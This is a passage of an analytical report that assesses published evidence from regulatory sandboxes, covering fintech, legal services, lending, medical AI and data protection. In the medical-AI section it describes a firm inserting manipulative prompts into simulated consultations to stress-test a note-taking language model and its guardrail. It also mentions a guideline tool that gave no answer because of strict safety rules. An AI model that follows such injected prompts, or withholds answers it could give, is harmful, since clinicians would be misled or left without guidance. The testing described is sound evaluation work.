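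The report measured some benefits to customers. People using one savings product saved significantly more than comparable customers without it, and one firm's transfers from Britain to South Africa cost 5 to 50 per cent less than the best alternative. But the FCA reported little about consumer protection beyond the safeguards themselves. All tests followed the standard safeguards, and one firm successfully used its exit plan after too few customers wanted its product. The FCA gave no figures for customers who complained or lost money, so readers cannot tell whether the safeguards prevented much harm or there was little harm to prevent.

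### What firms say they gained

Unlike funding data, interviews can show what happens between a firm and a regulator. Fahy's *Regulatory sandboxes and innovation in practice* (2022), a doctoral dissertation chapter, draws on interviews with 21 small and medium-sized fintech firms, 15 of which had taken part in the FCA's sandbox, and on questionnaires from 32 firms.

More than half of the firms interviewed said a sandbox test was mainly a way to find out whether they could sell the product legally, rather than whether the technology worked. In the questionnaire, a third of firms gave legal compliance as a reason to apply, twice as many as wanted cheaper or quicker authorisation. Several interviewed firms thought the sandbox was no faster or easier than the ordinary route. Others did not need relief from rules because hardly any applied to their product, and they would have preferred the FCA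 to publish clear guidance for the whole industry.

Several firms arrived with a complicated product, learned in conversations with FCA staff before the test began that it would trigger demanding requirements, and redesigned it. This is the best evidence in these studies that a sandbox can change how firms comply. A redesign could improve safety by removing a risky feature, but a firm can also redesign a product so that a protective rule no longer applies to it. The interviews do not show how often each happened.

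Fahy also found reasons for concern. FCA staff seldom gave definite answers, so firms proposed how the rules should apply to their products, and the FCA responded. This makes good use of the firms' knowledge, but it also gives them influence over the standards they must meet. Firms did not have to explain publicly why their tests failed, so other firms and foreign regulators could not learn from the failures. Some former participants were nervous about going back to the FCA with a new product because they trusted its innovation staff more than its enforcement officers. If such worries are common, the openness that Zetzsche et al. hope for may not last beyond the test.

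Some rejected applicants told Fahy that the FCA had turned them down because they could not yet explain the legal questions about their product or afford a lawyer to do so. Other firms thought this was a reasonable condition of entry. Any study of participants' later compliance would have the same selection effect as the survival figures.

*A journey through the FCA regulatory sandbox* (2018), which the consultancy Deloitte produced with the fintech industry body Innovate Finance, is more favourable. Deloitte interviewed several current and former participants, who said that acceptance had made them more credible to investors and customers. This agrees with the funding data. Many firms in Fahy's study had a similar experience, and in some cases FCA staff had personally reassured a bank or other partner that the test was acceptable.

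Firms value this credibility, but Brown and Piroska worry about it. A bank that hesitates to work with a start-up may be overcautious, or it may have noticed a real problem. The interviews show that admission can overcome the hesitation, but not whether the hesitation was justified, since neither Fahy nor Deloitte interviewed the firms' customers. The firms that Deloitte interviewed had also won a place, so they are the most likely to think well of the scheme.

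### Consumer harm and later compliance

None of these studies measured whether customers of sandbox firms suffered more or less harm than customers of similar firms outside the sandboxes. Cornelli and colleagues said that sandboxes were too new for them to judge the effects on consumers or financial stability. Hellmann and colleagues measured funding, company size and the number of new start-ups. Fahy and Deloitte recorded what firms thought. The FCA described its safeguards and a few gains to customers during tests. In the summary of its 2019 evaluation, it based its case for better consumer outcomes mainly on established companies responding by, for example, copying new products or forming partnerships with start-ups.

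None of these studies tracked whether firms obeyed the rules after leaving the sandbox. The closest evidence is the FCA's statement that most firms with a restricted authorisation went on to obtain a full one. This shows that they met the conditions for a licence after months of help from a case officer, but not that they kept to the rules once the help stopped. The FCA also reported that it authorised firms with innovation support about 40 per cent faster than usual, but faster authorisation is evidence of better compliance only if the checks were equally thorough.

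Researchers already have part of what they need to fill both gaps. The FCA publishes the names of the firms that test in its sandbox, and economists have matched those names with investment records. Researchers could also match them with complaints, compensation claims and enforcement action, and compare the results with those for firms that entered later. Similar complaint records exist for American lenders, some of which received relief from the rules.

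## Complaint and harm records where rules were waived

Two American authorities relaxed rules for particular firms and required those firms to report how their customers fared. Since 2020, the Utah Supreme Court, which regulates the state's legal profession, has let companies with non-lawyer owners or staff give legal help, and its officials have counted the complaints. In 2017, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, told the lender Upstart that the bureau's staff did not intend to take action against the company over its machine-learning credit model under a discrimination law. In return, Upstart had to share test results. Both records give more direct evidence about customers than the fintech studies do, but neither is close to a full count of harm.

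### How Utah's legal sandbox works

American states generally let only lawyers give legal advice or own law firms. Stanford Law School's *Regulatory Innovation at the Crossroads* (2025) argues that these rules worsen a shortage of legal help. Utah's sandbox, which is separate from the state's relief scheme for AI companies, can waive both rules, and applicants must name the ones they want waived.

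The scheme adapts a 2019 proposal by IAALS, a research institute at the University of Denver. Officials sort firms into tiers, mostly by how far a lawyer is involved:

- Low: lawyers do the work, but non-lawyers own part of the firm or share its fees.
- Moderate: a non-lawyer or a computer program gives the help, and a Utah lawyer oversees its development and checks quality.
- High: a non-lawyer or a program gives the help with little or no involvement from a lawyer.

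Officials merged the lowest two of the original four "risk levels" and renamed the tiers "innovation levels", partly because "risk" sounded negative. The tiers still reflect the presumed risk to the public, so the new name mostly makes them harder for clients to understand.

For every service, a firm must report what the client asked for and received, the area of law, the price, the legal outcome and any complaint. Firms in the moderate and high tiers report monthly, and those in the low tier report every three months. Clients can also complain directly to the Office of Legal Services Innovation, which runs the scheme.

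The office counts three kinds of harm. A client may get an inaccurate or inappropriate legal result, fail to use a legal right through ignorance or bad advice, or buy an unnecessary or inappropriate service. IAALS had proposed a broader list that included paying too much, which Utah's definitions do not cover. It had also proposed judging a legal result against the client's next best alternative.

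If the office finds that a complaint probably involves one of these harms, it asks the firm for an explanation and can then recommend suspending or terminating the firm. It can also order an audit, in which two lawyers independently review 20 of the firm's case files. High-tier firms must be audited, and the court decides case by case whether moderate-tier firms must be.

### Nine harm complaints in 76,000 services

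The number of harm complaints grew much more slowly than the number of services. The first row of the table comes from an early summary by IAALS and the second from a 2022 Stanford study, as reported in Above the Law's *Legal Reforms In Utah & Arizona Made Law Better* (2022). The third comes from *An Interim Evaluation of Utah’s Legal Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel, 2025), which IAALS published.

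| Count | Services | Harm complaints | Services per harm complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early summary | about 3,000 | 2 | 1,500 |
| June 2022 | about 23,400 | 6 | 3,892 |
| January 2024 | 76,216 | 9 | 8,468 |

Between the last two counts, the office recorded only three new harm complaints while firms delivered almost 53,000 services. The firms may have improved, but the kinds of work they did also changed. Wills and other end-of-life planning were the largest category for most of the first year and a half, but business, immigration and military matters later overtook them.

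The published figures are also inconsistent. Cornett and colleagues report 14 complaints of all kinds by January 2024, and they cite the office's report for a rate of one complaint per 4,011 services. Fourteen complaints would be one per 5,444 services, while the published rate implies 19 complaints. Complaints were rare either way, but errors like this are easier to catch when the underlying reports remain public.

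Most of these services involved less change than the word "sandbox" suggests, because lawyers, their employees or form-filling software with a lawyer involved provided about 60,000 of them. Other non-lawyers or software provided only 13,932. The court authorised one high-tier firm, which withdrew before serving anyone. The record therefore provides no evidence about software that gives legal advice without a lawyer.

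The published totals also don't break the complaints down by type of provider. Depending on how many of the nine harm complaints concerned non-lawyers and their software, the rate for that group could be anywhere from zero to about one in 1,550 services, more than five times the overall rate.

*Legal Innovation After Reform* (Engstrom, Knowlton and Ricca, 2025), Stanford's follow-up to its 2022 study, concludes that consumer harm in Utah and Arizona "remains minimal". The main evaluators of the Utah scheme also helped to create it. IAALS is assessing an adaptation of its own proposal. Lucy Ricca, a co-author of that proposal and of both Stanford reports, was the first director of the Utah office and still sat on one of its bodies in 2022, according to an editor's note on an article by Ricca and Ambrose. The counts come from the office's reports, so these ties don't make them wrong, but the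 ties are a reason to check whether the counts justify the word "minimal".

### What clients do not complain about

A client who loses a legal right through ignorance is unlikely to know there is anything to complain about. A badly drafted will may cause no trouble until the client has died. A mistake in an immigration application may be discovered only years later, and the client may then blame the government.

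Clients who notice a problem have little reason to report it. The Utah State Bar's *Sandbox Complaint Form* says that the office does not help resolve individual complaints. Someone who wants a refund would probably do better to argue with the firm or find a lawyer.

If every harmed client complained, nine complaints would mean that about 0.01 per cent of services caused harm. If only one in 100 did, the figure would be about 900 services, or 1.2 per cent. Nobody has measured the share of harmed clients who complain, so the complaint data are not enough to tell which figure is closer. The rate per person is also higher than the rate per service, because one client may receive several services.

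Audits could find harm that clients overlook. The office completed three, all of moderate-tier firms. It found no substantial harm and judged the work at least satisfactory. If each audit covered the standard 20 files, the auditors read 60. By the rule of three, finding no harm in 60 randomly chosen files is still compatible with harm in up to 5 per cent of cases. The office's procedure is for the firm to gather the files, so the sample may not have been random.

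The most serious gap is the lack of a comparison group. Under one of the sandbox's founding principles, officials should judge risk against the legal services already available. But Cornett and colleagues found no equivalent data on ordinary lawyers, so it is unclear whether nine harm complaints is better or worse than usual. Many clients would otherwise have had no legal help, so the fairest comparison for them may be with people who handled the same problem alone.

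Arizona abolished its restriction on who may own a law firm instead of waiving it for chosen applicants, so its reform is closer to simplification than to a sandbox. The Stanford study found no reported complaints against Arizona's new firms by 2022. But only Utah required firms to report complaints systematically, so Arizona's zero is weaker evidence of safety than Utah's nine complaints. The number of such firms in Arizona has since grown from 19 to 136, according to Engstrom and colleagues, who also note rising private-equity ownership and a concentration in personal-injury work.

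### Why Utah narrowed the scheme

In Utah, by contrast, Engstrom and colleagues report that participation fell from 39 firms in 2022 to 11 by 2025. The state bar's current client feedback form lists seven firms.

The court made the main changes in two letters. In March 2023 it required new applicants to show that they would reach underserved clients, introduced fees, ordered background checks on owners and moved administration of the office to the state bar. In September 2024 it required firms to reach underserved people in Utah specifically, told the office to list existing firms that did not do so, and excluded for-profit immigration services. The court explained that low-tier firms were using a disproportionate share of the office's resources.

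In an interim report to the Utah Supreme Court (2026), a committee found that some firms based outside Utah had exploited the relaxed rules to market themselves, often without showing any clear benefit to Utahns. It also found that no firm using the new ownership structures had demonstrated a measurable effect on access to justice. This resembles riskwashing, and some of the scheme's leaders had told Cornett and colleagues that firms were presenting authorisation as a kind of endorsement by the court. The September 2024 letter ended the requirement to display an official "Authorized Legal Services Entity" badge.

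Neither account attributes the narrowing to rising complaints. Utah mainly found that supervising the scheme cost too much for its demonstrated benefit, which matters even if very few clients came to harm. The pilot is due to end in 2027.

The court also accepted that waiting for complaints was too passive. Since March 2023, firms have had to ask every client how likely they are to recommend the service, along with an open question. The suggested wording for the open question is "How did you benefit from using this legal service?" A client who lost money could still say so, but the question is worded as if the service helped.

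### Upstart's no-action letter

Upstart's credit model used machine learning and "alternative data", information not normally found in credit files, such as an applicant's education. Such data can help people with short credit histories, but they can also stand in for race. Upstart wanted assurance that its model would not lead to a case against the company under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination in lending.

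In September 2017 the CFPB issued its first no-action letter, stating that its staff had "no present intent" to recommend supervisory or enforcement action against Upstart under the Act. The letter covered only the model described in Upstart's application and did not endorse any variable or technique. It was closer to an assurance about enforcement than to a waiver, because Upstart still had to obey the Act. According to a law-firm summary on Mondaq, no court or other agency had to defer to the letter.

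In return, Upstart had to tell the CFPB about the applications it received, how it decided which loans to approve, how it would reduce risks to consumers and whether its model widened access to credit. It also had to follow a confidential compliance plan and share the results of its fair-lending tests.

The CFPB published a comparison with a traditional lending model in August 2019. Upstart's model approved 27 per cent more applicants, at average interest rates 16 per cent lower. This is a relative reduction, equivalent to a fall from 20 per cent to 16.8 per cent. RegReport's *Bureau asserts use of ‘alternative data’ by one firm reaped benefits* (2019) lists the gains for particular groups:

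- Applicants with credit scores between 620 and 660, slightly below what lenders usually call prime, were about twice as likely to be approved.
- Applicants under 25 were 32 per cent more likely to be approved.
- Applicants with incomes below $50,000 were 13 per cent more likely to be approved.

The CFPB added that the results for minority, female and older applicants showed no disparities that required further analysis under the compliance plan.

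These results are encouraging, and Utah has nothing comparable because it never had a comparison group. However, the published figures cover only approvals and interest rates, not how many of the extra borrowers later struggled to repay. A loan to someone who cannot afford it counts as a gain in approvals but may leave the borrower worse off.

The finding about disparities also depends on what the CFPB compared. Suppose a traditional model approves 50 per cent of white applicants and 30 per cent of Black applicants, and a new model approves 60 per cent and 36 per cent. Approval rates have risen by a fifth for both groups, but the gap between them has widened from 20 to 24 percentage points. Outsiders could not tell how large a gap would have triggered further analysis, because the compliance plan was secret.

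In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, tested the model by requesting quotes for invented applicants who differed only in where they had studied. The graduate of Howard University, a historically Black university, would have paid nearly $3,500 more over five years for a $30,000 loan than the graduate of New York University. A few invented applicants cannot show how the model treated Black borrowers on average, but the test did reveal a difference that real applicants could not have seen, because each receives only their own quote. Complaint records would therefore be almost useless for detecting this kind of discrimination.

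Upstart publicised the CFPB's comparison on its website and described the Bureau as one of the country's leading consumer regulators. This probably gave Upstart some of the benefit of an endorsement, despite the letter's disclaimer.

Upstart's model was in wide use by 2021, when its partner banks made 1.3 million loans worth $11.8 billion while a CFPB letter was still in force. In 2022 Upstart planned to add many new variables and did not want to wait for the CFPB to review them, so it asked the CFPB to end the arrangement, and the CFPB terminated the letter. The CFPB then said the letter had immunised Upstart against fair-lending charges over its algorithm, a much stronger description than the cautious one it gave in 2017. Upstart said that it would keep testing every loan application for fairness and that the process had "made us a better company".

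### What mandatory reporting added

Utah required participating firms to report how many services they provided, so its regulator could compare complaints with the volume of services. Regulators of ordinary lawyers also receive complaints, but without a count of services they cannot tell whether ten complaints are many or few. The CFPB regularly received results on how Upstart's model treated different groups, which it would normally have had to request or collect in an examination. In both schemes, firms accepted closer monitoring in exchange for relief from rules.

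Both arrangements relied on information from the firms themselves, and both were fragile. Upstart could give up its protection when review became inconvenient, and its special reporting duties presumably ended with the letter. In Utah, one firm called data reporting the hardest part of participating, and the committee's interim report said that tracking complaints and data took a lot of staff time and money. The office published its last full monthly report for January 2024 and removed the archive a year later. It has since resumed publishing monthly figures, but in much less detail.

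Utah also left its best data largely unused. Firms had to report the legal outcome of every service, but the figures that Cornett and colleagues extracted from the monthly reports include complaints and not outcomes. For work that ends in court, such as clearing a criminal record or obtaining a protective order, researchers could compare sandbox clients' results with court records for people who hired an ordinary lawyer or had no help. That would reveal some of the harm that clients never report and supply the missing comparison group.

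## Reports from medical-device sandboxes and pilots

Utah and the CFPB relied on firms to report how their customers fared. Britain's sandbox for medical AI, the AI Airlock, relies on firms even more, because they also run the tests and analyse the results. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices, opened it in spring 2024 to find out where device law fits AI badly. The MHRA has published much more detail about the tests than the FCA gave for its fintech firms, and the failures are the most informative part.

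### How the AI Airlock works

The pilot ran until March 2025. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025), about 40 organisations applied and five won places, but one went into administration, so four finished. The agency preferred firms that were ready to test and had their own data, so their results are a poor guide to how the average maker of medical AI behaves. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) covers the year to March 2026, when the agency accepted seven of 51 applicants.

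The MHRA uses three kinds of test. In a simulation workshop, regulators, doctors, engineers and patients discuss a product and debate invented scenarios. In virtual testing, the firm runs its program on stored or synthetic data. In "real-world" testing, the program works on real or realistic cases, but its output does not affect anyone's treatment. Three of the seven products in the second phase went through all three, and the other four had only a workshop.

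The MHRA describes no waivers in either phase. Firms signed terms that were not legally binding, and the agency did not assess whether any product met the legal requirements, so no firm left with an approval or a shortcut to one. In the pilot, MHRA staff did not see the products' technical files or test data. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), which collects the firms' own accounts, confirms that the agency advised on questions and methods while the firms did all the virtual and real-world testing and analysis. Relying on the firms' own work in this way would be a serious flaw in an approval process. It matters less here because a good result did not let a firm sell anything, but readers still have to check the firms' conclusions against their figures.

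### A note-taking tool that strays beyond notes

TORTUS AI makes a program that transcribes medical consultations and uses a language model to draft the clinical note. The clinician must check the draft before it enters the patient's record. TORTUS sells the program as a Class I device, the lowest-risk class, in which makers certify their own products. If the program began to inform diagnosis or treatment, it could fall into Class IIa, which would require assessment by an Approved Body, an outside organisation that checks devices.

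The program could cross that line if TORTUS added features such as coding diagnoses, recommending guidelines or ordering tests. The language model could also cross it by hallucinating, which means inventing content that has no basis in the consultation. In one note the program recorded advice to seek help if symptoms got worse, although the clinician had never given it. In another it stated that the patient had not been exposed to asbestos at work, which could lead a later doctor to overlook a lung disease.

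TORTUS measured the second problem, which it called drift. Its software split each note into short passages and checked whether the transcript or anything the clinician had typed supported them. A second language model then judged whether each unsupported passage could change a diagnosis, change a prescription, or plausibly affect clinical decisions in any other way. TORTUS counted the whole note as having drifted if any passage met any of these criteria.

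TORTUS tested two safeguards. "The Shell" compares the draft with the transcript and removes or corrects unsupported content. The "context guardrail" screens what clinicians type into a text box for instructions outside the program's purpose. The firm tried every combination of the two on 580 real consultations and 100 simulated ones. It had inserted prompts into the simulated consultations, such as a request for the most likely diagnosis and a treatment plan.

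| Safeguards switched on | Simulated notes with drift | Real notes with drift |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 56% | 39% |
| Context guardrail only | 42% | 30% |
| Shell only | 13% | 17% |
| Both | 10% | 20% |

The Shell worked in both settings, but the guardrail helped only in the simulation. TORTUS found no effect on real notes in its statistical model. The 30 per cent in the table, which seems to contradict this, is probably a misprint. The standard deviation printed beside it, 0.49, fits a rate of about 40 per cent, and the share of drifting passages hardly changed. TORTUS says the guardrail failed because real clinicians rarely try to manipulate the program. They also typed something into the box in only 15 per cent of consultations, so the guardrail usually had nothing to screen. The MHRA sensibly concluded that a firm that tests only against hostile users may prepare for rare problems and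 miss ordinary ones.

A low error rate per passage can still mean that many notes contain an error. In the Shell result, with both safeguards on, the judge found drift in only about 1.2 per cent of the passages in an average real note. If a typical note has 17 passages and errors fall independently, about 19 per cent of notes (1 − 0.988^17) would contain at least one error, which is close to what TORTUS found.

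The judge seems to have treated almost every invention as a risk to clinical decisions, a problem that TORTUS does not discuss. In a larger sample of 1,745 real consultations with the safeguards off, 3.0 per cent of passages had no support, and the judge found drift in 2.9 per cent. With both safeguards on, the figures were 1.1 and 1.2 per cent. The figures for simulated notes match just as closely. The judge's approach is understandable, since nearly any false statement could affect some decision. But it makes the 20 per cent a good measure of how often notes contain inventions and a poor measure of how often the program acts like a diagnostic device. In the simulated notes with both safeguards on, only 0.3 per cent had drift related to a diagnosis and 1 per cent had drift related to a prescription. TORTUS put another 12 per cent under "other", which is more than its own total of 10 per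 cent, so at least one of these numbers is wrong.

The pilot had already given reasons for caution about using language models as judges. Philips was developing a tool that drafts the summary of a radiology report. It asked two radiologists whether they agreed with a language model's scores for 70 summaries. They rejected 22 per cent of the model's scores for whether the summary was grounded in the report, and 35 per cent of those for completeness. The model also gave higher scores to summaries that included recommendations, even inappropriate ones.

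TORTUS handled more than 53,000 consultations in a seven-day sample. If 20 per cent of the drafts contained drift, more than 10,000 notes would have been affected that week. Clinicians may have corrected most of them, but TORTUS did not measure how many invented details remained after clinicians checked the notes, which is the number that matters most for patients.

The test did not settle the regulatory question. The MHRA regards hallucinations as safety risks for the maker to control, and says a product has a new purpose when the maker designs it to support clinical decisions. On this view, accidental drift alone, however large, would not move the program into Class IIa. TORTUS replied that a class based only on the maker's stated purpose may not be enough for language models. The experts at the workshop could not agree where documentation ends and decision support begins, and nobody proposed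 a threshold. Members of the MHRA's expert committee also noted that nobody verifies a Class I maker's statement of purpose before the product goes on sale.

Numan, the other firm that worked on this question, came closer to an answer about added features. It runs a weight-loss service with an AI coach, Nu, which it regards as a wellbeing product outside device law. Workshop participants accepted general advice on diet and exercise as wellbeing support. They became doubtful when Nu explained a patient's own blood results, and more so when it also remembered the patient's history, though each feature looked harmless alone. Participants gave weight to disclaimers when discussing wording in the abstract, but once they saw concrete scenarios they relied on what the product did. The MHRA now advises makers to review the combined effect of their features periodically, which seems right for software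 that gains small features over time.

### A guideline tool that sometimes stays silent

AutoMedica's SmartGuideline answers doctors' questions about official British treatment guidelines. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up relevant passages in a trusted collection and a language model writes an answer from them. The firm wanted to know whether this design could control hallucinations well enough to satisfy existing risk-management rules. Doctors put questions to either SmartGuideline or ChatGPT-4o without knowing which they were using, and human evaluators checked the answers.

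In the main test, SmartGuideline gave no hallucinated answers to 436 questions, while ChatGPT-4o gave 23, or 5.3 per cent. By the rule of three, SmartGuideline's true rate could be as high as 0.7 per cent. The gap is less dramatic than it looks because only seven of the 23 were factual errors. Most of the rest were correct statements that the sources did not support or answers that cited the wrong guideline. AutoMedica also took its questions from the same kinds of guidance as SmartGuideline's collection, so the test gives little evidence of how SmartGuideline performs on questions outside that guidance.

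An early version of SmartGuideline failed to answer 35 of 413 questions, or 8.5 per cent, partly because its strict safety rules made it struggle with unusual wording. After AutoMedica added drug data and improved the system, the rate fell to 1.1 per cent. The remaining failures could still be arbitrary. For example, SmartGuideline listed the signs that a patient with a venous leg ulcer needs referral, but gave no answer when a doctor asked for the "referral criteria".

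AutoMedica gave these missing answers the lowest possible severity score because they give a doctor nothing false to act on. That score is too low, because a doctor who gets no answer may assume that no guidance exists, or may guess. The MHRA recommended that guidance encourage retrieval and that firms retest the whole product after any change, in case a fix for one kind of error makes another more common.

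### Do doctors keep checking?

Many makers of medical AI rely on a clinician to catch errors, so it matters whether clinicians keep looking for them. Newton's Tree, a firm that monitors AI in hospitals, tested a dashboard with chest X-ray programs at hospitals in Leeds and Glasgow. The dashboard tracks the quality of the images going into a program, changes in the program's output, and how often staff agree with it.

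Agreement between human readers and the AI rose over time in Glasgow but stayed stable in Leeds. All four Glasgow readers were trainees, and some of their sessions were at night or early in the morning. Three of the four Leeds readers were radiographers with more than ten years' experience, and all four worked normal office hours. Newton's Tree suggested that tired and inexperienced readers had begun to accept the program's suggestions without thinking, known as automation bias.

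This is plausible, but the study cannot confirm it. Agreement could also have risen because the trainees got better at reading X-rays or rightly came to trust an accurate program. To tell these explanations apart, the firm would have to look at cases in which the program was wrong and check whether readers followed it more often over time. With four readers at each site, the study also cannot separate the effect of inexperience from that of night work. Newton's Tree called the results interim and wrote that they "may suggest a susceptibility to automation bias". In its summary, the MHRA reported that a "pattern of over-reliance" had been identified, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

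The idea nevertheless became one of the main conclusions of the second phase, in which the MHRA warned against treating human review as a fixed safeguard. The support came mostly from workshop participants, who expected clinicians to check TORTUS's notes less closely as they got used to accurate ones. Some suggested recording how long clinicians spend on each note and how much they edit it, which would take little extra work because the software already has the information.

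### What the evaluators found and what has changed

The MHRA commissioned an independent evaluation of each phase. For the pilot, a University of Nottingham team led by Carl Macrae observed meetings and interviewed 25 people in 29 sessions. The university was represented in the pilot's governance groups, so the evaluation was not fully independent. Participants found the sandbox open and collaborative but thought the short timetable had kept the tests shallow. One welcomed the chance to "venture into the grey" with a regulator instead of hearing it paraphrase the law.

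The research agency Woodnewton evaluated the second phase and found similar satisfaction. Firms and experts consistently said they wanted the discussions to lead to clearer guidance and policy changes. Technical experts thought testing should last six to twelve months, but firms had spent only about five months on it. Both evaluations are useful for improving the sandbox, but neither examined whether the products became safer or included a comparison group of makers outside the Airlock.

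The Airlock has done well at sharing safety lessons, but changes to rules and practice have been slower. Other firms can read what failed in the TORTUS and AutoMedica tests, whereas the firms that Fahy interviewed about the FCA's sandbox did not have to explain their failures publicly. The pilot ended with 40 recommendations, and in October 2025 the MHRA promised that they would inform guidance then in development. In June 2026 the MHRA was still recommending new guidance on the purpose of AI software, performance measures for AI diagnostic tests and advance plans for updates.

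The clearest legal change concerns these plans. The draft Medical Devices (Amendment) Regulations 2026, which appeared while the MHRA was writing up the second phase, included provisions for them. The Airlock may have improved the draft but probably did not prompt these provisions, since the MHRA had already published principles for such plans and worked on them with foreign regulators. New post-market surveillance duties took effect after the pilot closed, but they were also already in preparation before the firms reported.

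The other route to change runs through the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), an advisory body that the MHRA set up in September 2025. The agency says in the MHRA's *Advancing AI Regulation in Healthcare* (2026) that the Airlock contributed directly to the Commission's evidence. The Commission published its recommendations in September 2026, and the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) lists the main ones:

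- New AI models would get staged authorisation, much as learner drivers carry L-plates, and would work under close supervision until they had proved themselves.
- Makers would have to monitor their devices continuously in use.
- The public could search for safety information on a device, including any harm linked to it.
- The MHRA would get stronger enforcement powers.

HTN, a health-technology news site, reports that the Commission wants wider use of regulatory sandboxes. Staged authorisation would go further than the Airlock, because a product would treat real patients while the regulator was still gathering evidence.

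The Commission's proposal for continuous monitoring matches what the pilot recommended after the Newton's Tree study. Newton's Tree, which sells monitoring, publicly welcomed the proposal. The recommendation is probably sound, since rare failures appear only after launch, but it is awkward that the firm that ran the supporting test stands to gain from the rule. The government has promised a formal response but had not given one when the Commission reported. It is paying £1.2 million a year for a third phase of the Airlock, from 2026 to 2029.

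### The FDA's attempt to assess firms

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried a bolder approach than the Airlock in its software precertification pilot, which ran from 2017 to 2022. Software makers update their products constantly, but the FDA's device reviews suit products that rarely change. The agency therefore explored whether it could examine a company once and then review that company's individual products more lightly.

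The FDA chose nine companies, including Apple, Fitbit, Samsung, Roche and the start-up Pear Therapeutics, from more than 100 applicants. Under the plan, it would first appraise a company on patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and a proactive culture. If the company passed, each of its new products would get a shorter review or none, depending on the product's risk. In return, the company would collect data on how its products performed in use. FDA staff visited the companies. From 2019, they also re-examined software that the agency had already reviewed in full, to check whether an appraisal and a short review would have given them enough information.

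The obstacle was that American law requires the FDA to judge the device. On the most common route to market, known as 510(k), a maker must show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. On the De Novo route, for new types of device with low or moderate risk, it must give reasonable assurance that the product is safe and effective. A company's excellent record cannot replace this evidence. The FDA therefore had to fit the pilot into the De Novo route, where it found few suitable products. Using that route also meant that once the FDA granted a De Novo request, other makers could claim equivalence to the new device, including makers the agency had never appraised.

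Three Democratic senators, including Elizabeth Warren, questioned the pilot's legal basis in 2018. The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022 and concluded that the approach would need new legislation.

The pilot never tested its assumption that well-run companies make safer software. Its nine volunteer companies were far too few to compare with other makers on faults or injuries after launch. A company's condition can also change after its appraisal. Pear Therapeutics filed for bankruptcy in April 2023, seven months after the pilot ended, and a bankrupt company is unlikely to monitor its products closely.

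The EU's pharmaceutical reform would give medicines regulators the kind of legal basis the FDA lacked. Under its 2023 proposal, the European Commission could set up a sandbox for a medicine that cannot be developed under the normal requirements because of scientific or regulatory obstacles. Any resulting authorisation would at first last no longer than the sandbox.

### Agreeing on updates in advance

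In December 2022, three months after the FDA gave up on precertification, Congress explicitly authorized it to approve a narrower tool, the predetermined change control plan. In this plan, the maker describes the updates it expects to make when it first applies for approval. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can release those updates without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. In its guidance, the FDA asks for a description of the changes, a protocol for testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The FDA still judges a particular product, which avoids the legal problem that ended precertification.

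The case for these plans is partly about safety. If every significant update needs a fresh assessment, a maker may put off correcting a known fault. Panakeia, a firm in the Airlock, made a new version of its program for examining images of bowel-cancer tissue. The new version had cleaner data and performed better, but its purpose and risk class were the same. Panakeia could not tell from current guidance when such an improvement counts as significant. Without clearer rules, makers may resubmit everything and delay useful fixes, or decide for themselves that a risky change is minor.

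The most detailed plan in the Airlock came from NHS England, for a program that summarises a patient's hospital stay at discharge. It covered changes to the prompts, the reference data, the underlying language model and the monitoring. For each, it set out what would trigger the change, what evidence the team would need and who had to approve it. Before an update, the team would measure the same things as in daily use, including the rate of hallucinations and the completeness of summaries, and would block any update that missed a threshold.

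Plans like this are hard to write because the size of a technical change is a poor guide to its risk. DeepX Health, whose program sorts skin lesions for possible cancer, asked whether a plan could let it gradually reduce how often a clinician confirms the result. This would remove a safeguard for patients without changing the model, so a regulator who read only the list of software changes would miss it. The firm also made the best safety argument for these plans, which is that if monitoring showed the program did worse on darker skin, a plan could let the firm retrain it promptly. The firm would still have to prove that retraining had not made the program worse for other patients, and British data on skin tone are scarce.

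It is also hard to set a threshold for investigating a program when cases are rare. Eye2Gene, which helps to identify inherited eye diseases, is used on few patients, and genetic tests often fail to confirm the diagnosis. Suppose a program is meant to detect 90 per cent of cases and a clinic has 20 confirmed cases in a year. The program would be expected to miss two, so the maker might decide to investigate if it misses four or more. A program that still detects 90 per cent would trigger a false alarm in about 13 per cent of years. If the detection rate had dropped to 80 per cent, the rule would trigger an investigation in only about 59 per cent of years. Makers could pool data from many clinics, but then the average might hide a fault at one clinic.

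Britain's draft regulations would allow these plans only for products that an Approved Body assesses. This excludes Class I devices such as the TORTUS program and general diagnostic tests such as Panakeia's. Makers of these products can already update them without outside review, and they have no duty to set limits on their updates in advance.

So far the Airlock has produced evidence on how to design a plan, but none on what happens to patients afterwards, because British law had no provision for these plans during the tests. The United States should provide better evidence, since the FDA has approved devices with plans attached. Researchers could compare recalls and reported malfunctions for these devices with those for similar devices whose makers submit each update separately, as others have compared recalls across the FDA's existing routes to market. They would need to know when each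 device changed, which may be hard to find out because a maker following its plan records the update in its own files instead of sending the FDA a new application.

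## Reports from data-protection sandboxes

In the AI Airlock, firms measured how often their products failed. Data-protection sandboxes publish far fewer measurements, because most of their work happens on paper, before a product has many users. The ICO has run the oldest of these schemes since 2019. It advises companies, charities and public bodies with new uses of personal data, mainly on the UK GDPR, the British version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Norway and France have similar schemes. All three leave the law in force, but the ICO has proposed another kind of sandbox that could suspend parts of it.

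### From application to exit report

An organisation first sends the ICO an expression of interest. If staff think the project is worthwhile, they discuss its scope and invite a formal application. In the first round, applicants had to show an innovative use of personal data, a public benefit and a real "grey area" in the law.

In its guide for applicants, the ICO promises successful applicants that an inadvertent breach during development "will not immediately lead to regulatory action", provided they keep up a cooperative dialogue. ICO staff and the participant agree a plan within four weeks of their first meeting. Much of the work that follows is mapping where personal data goes and reviewing the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), in which an organisation identifies the risks its data use poses to people and explains how it will reduce them. At the end, the ICO consults the participant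 and publishes an exit report.

A participant that suffers a reportable data breach must still tell the ICO within 72 hours. The sandbox team does not look for violations elsewhere in the organisation. This probably makes participants more willing to talk, but it also means a favourable exit report is no evidence of how the organisation handles the rest of its data.

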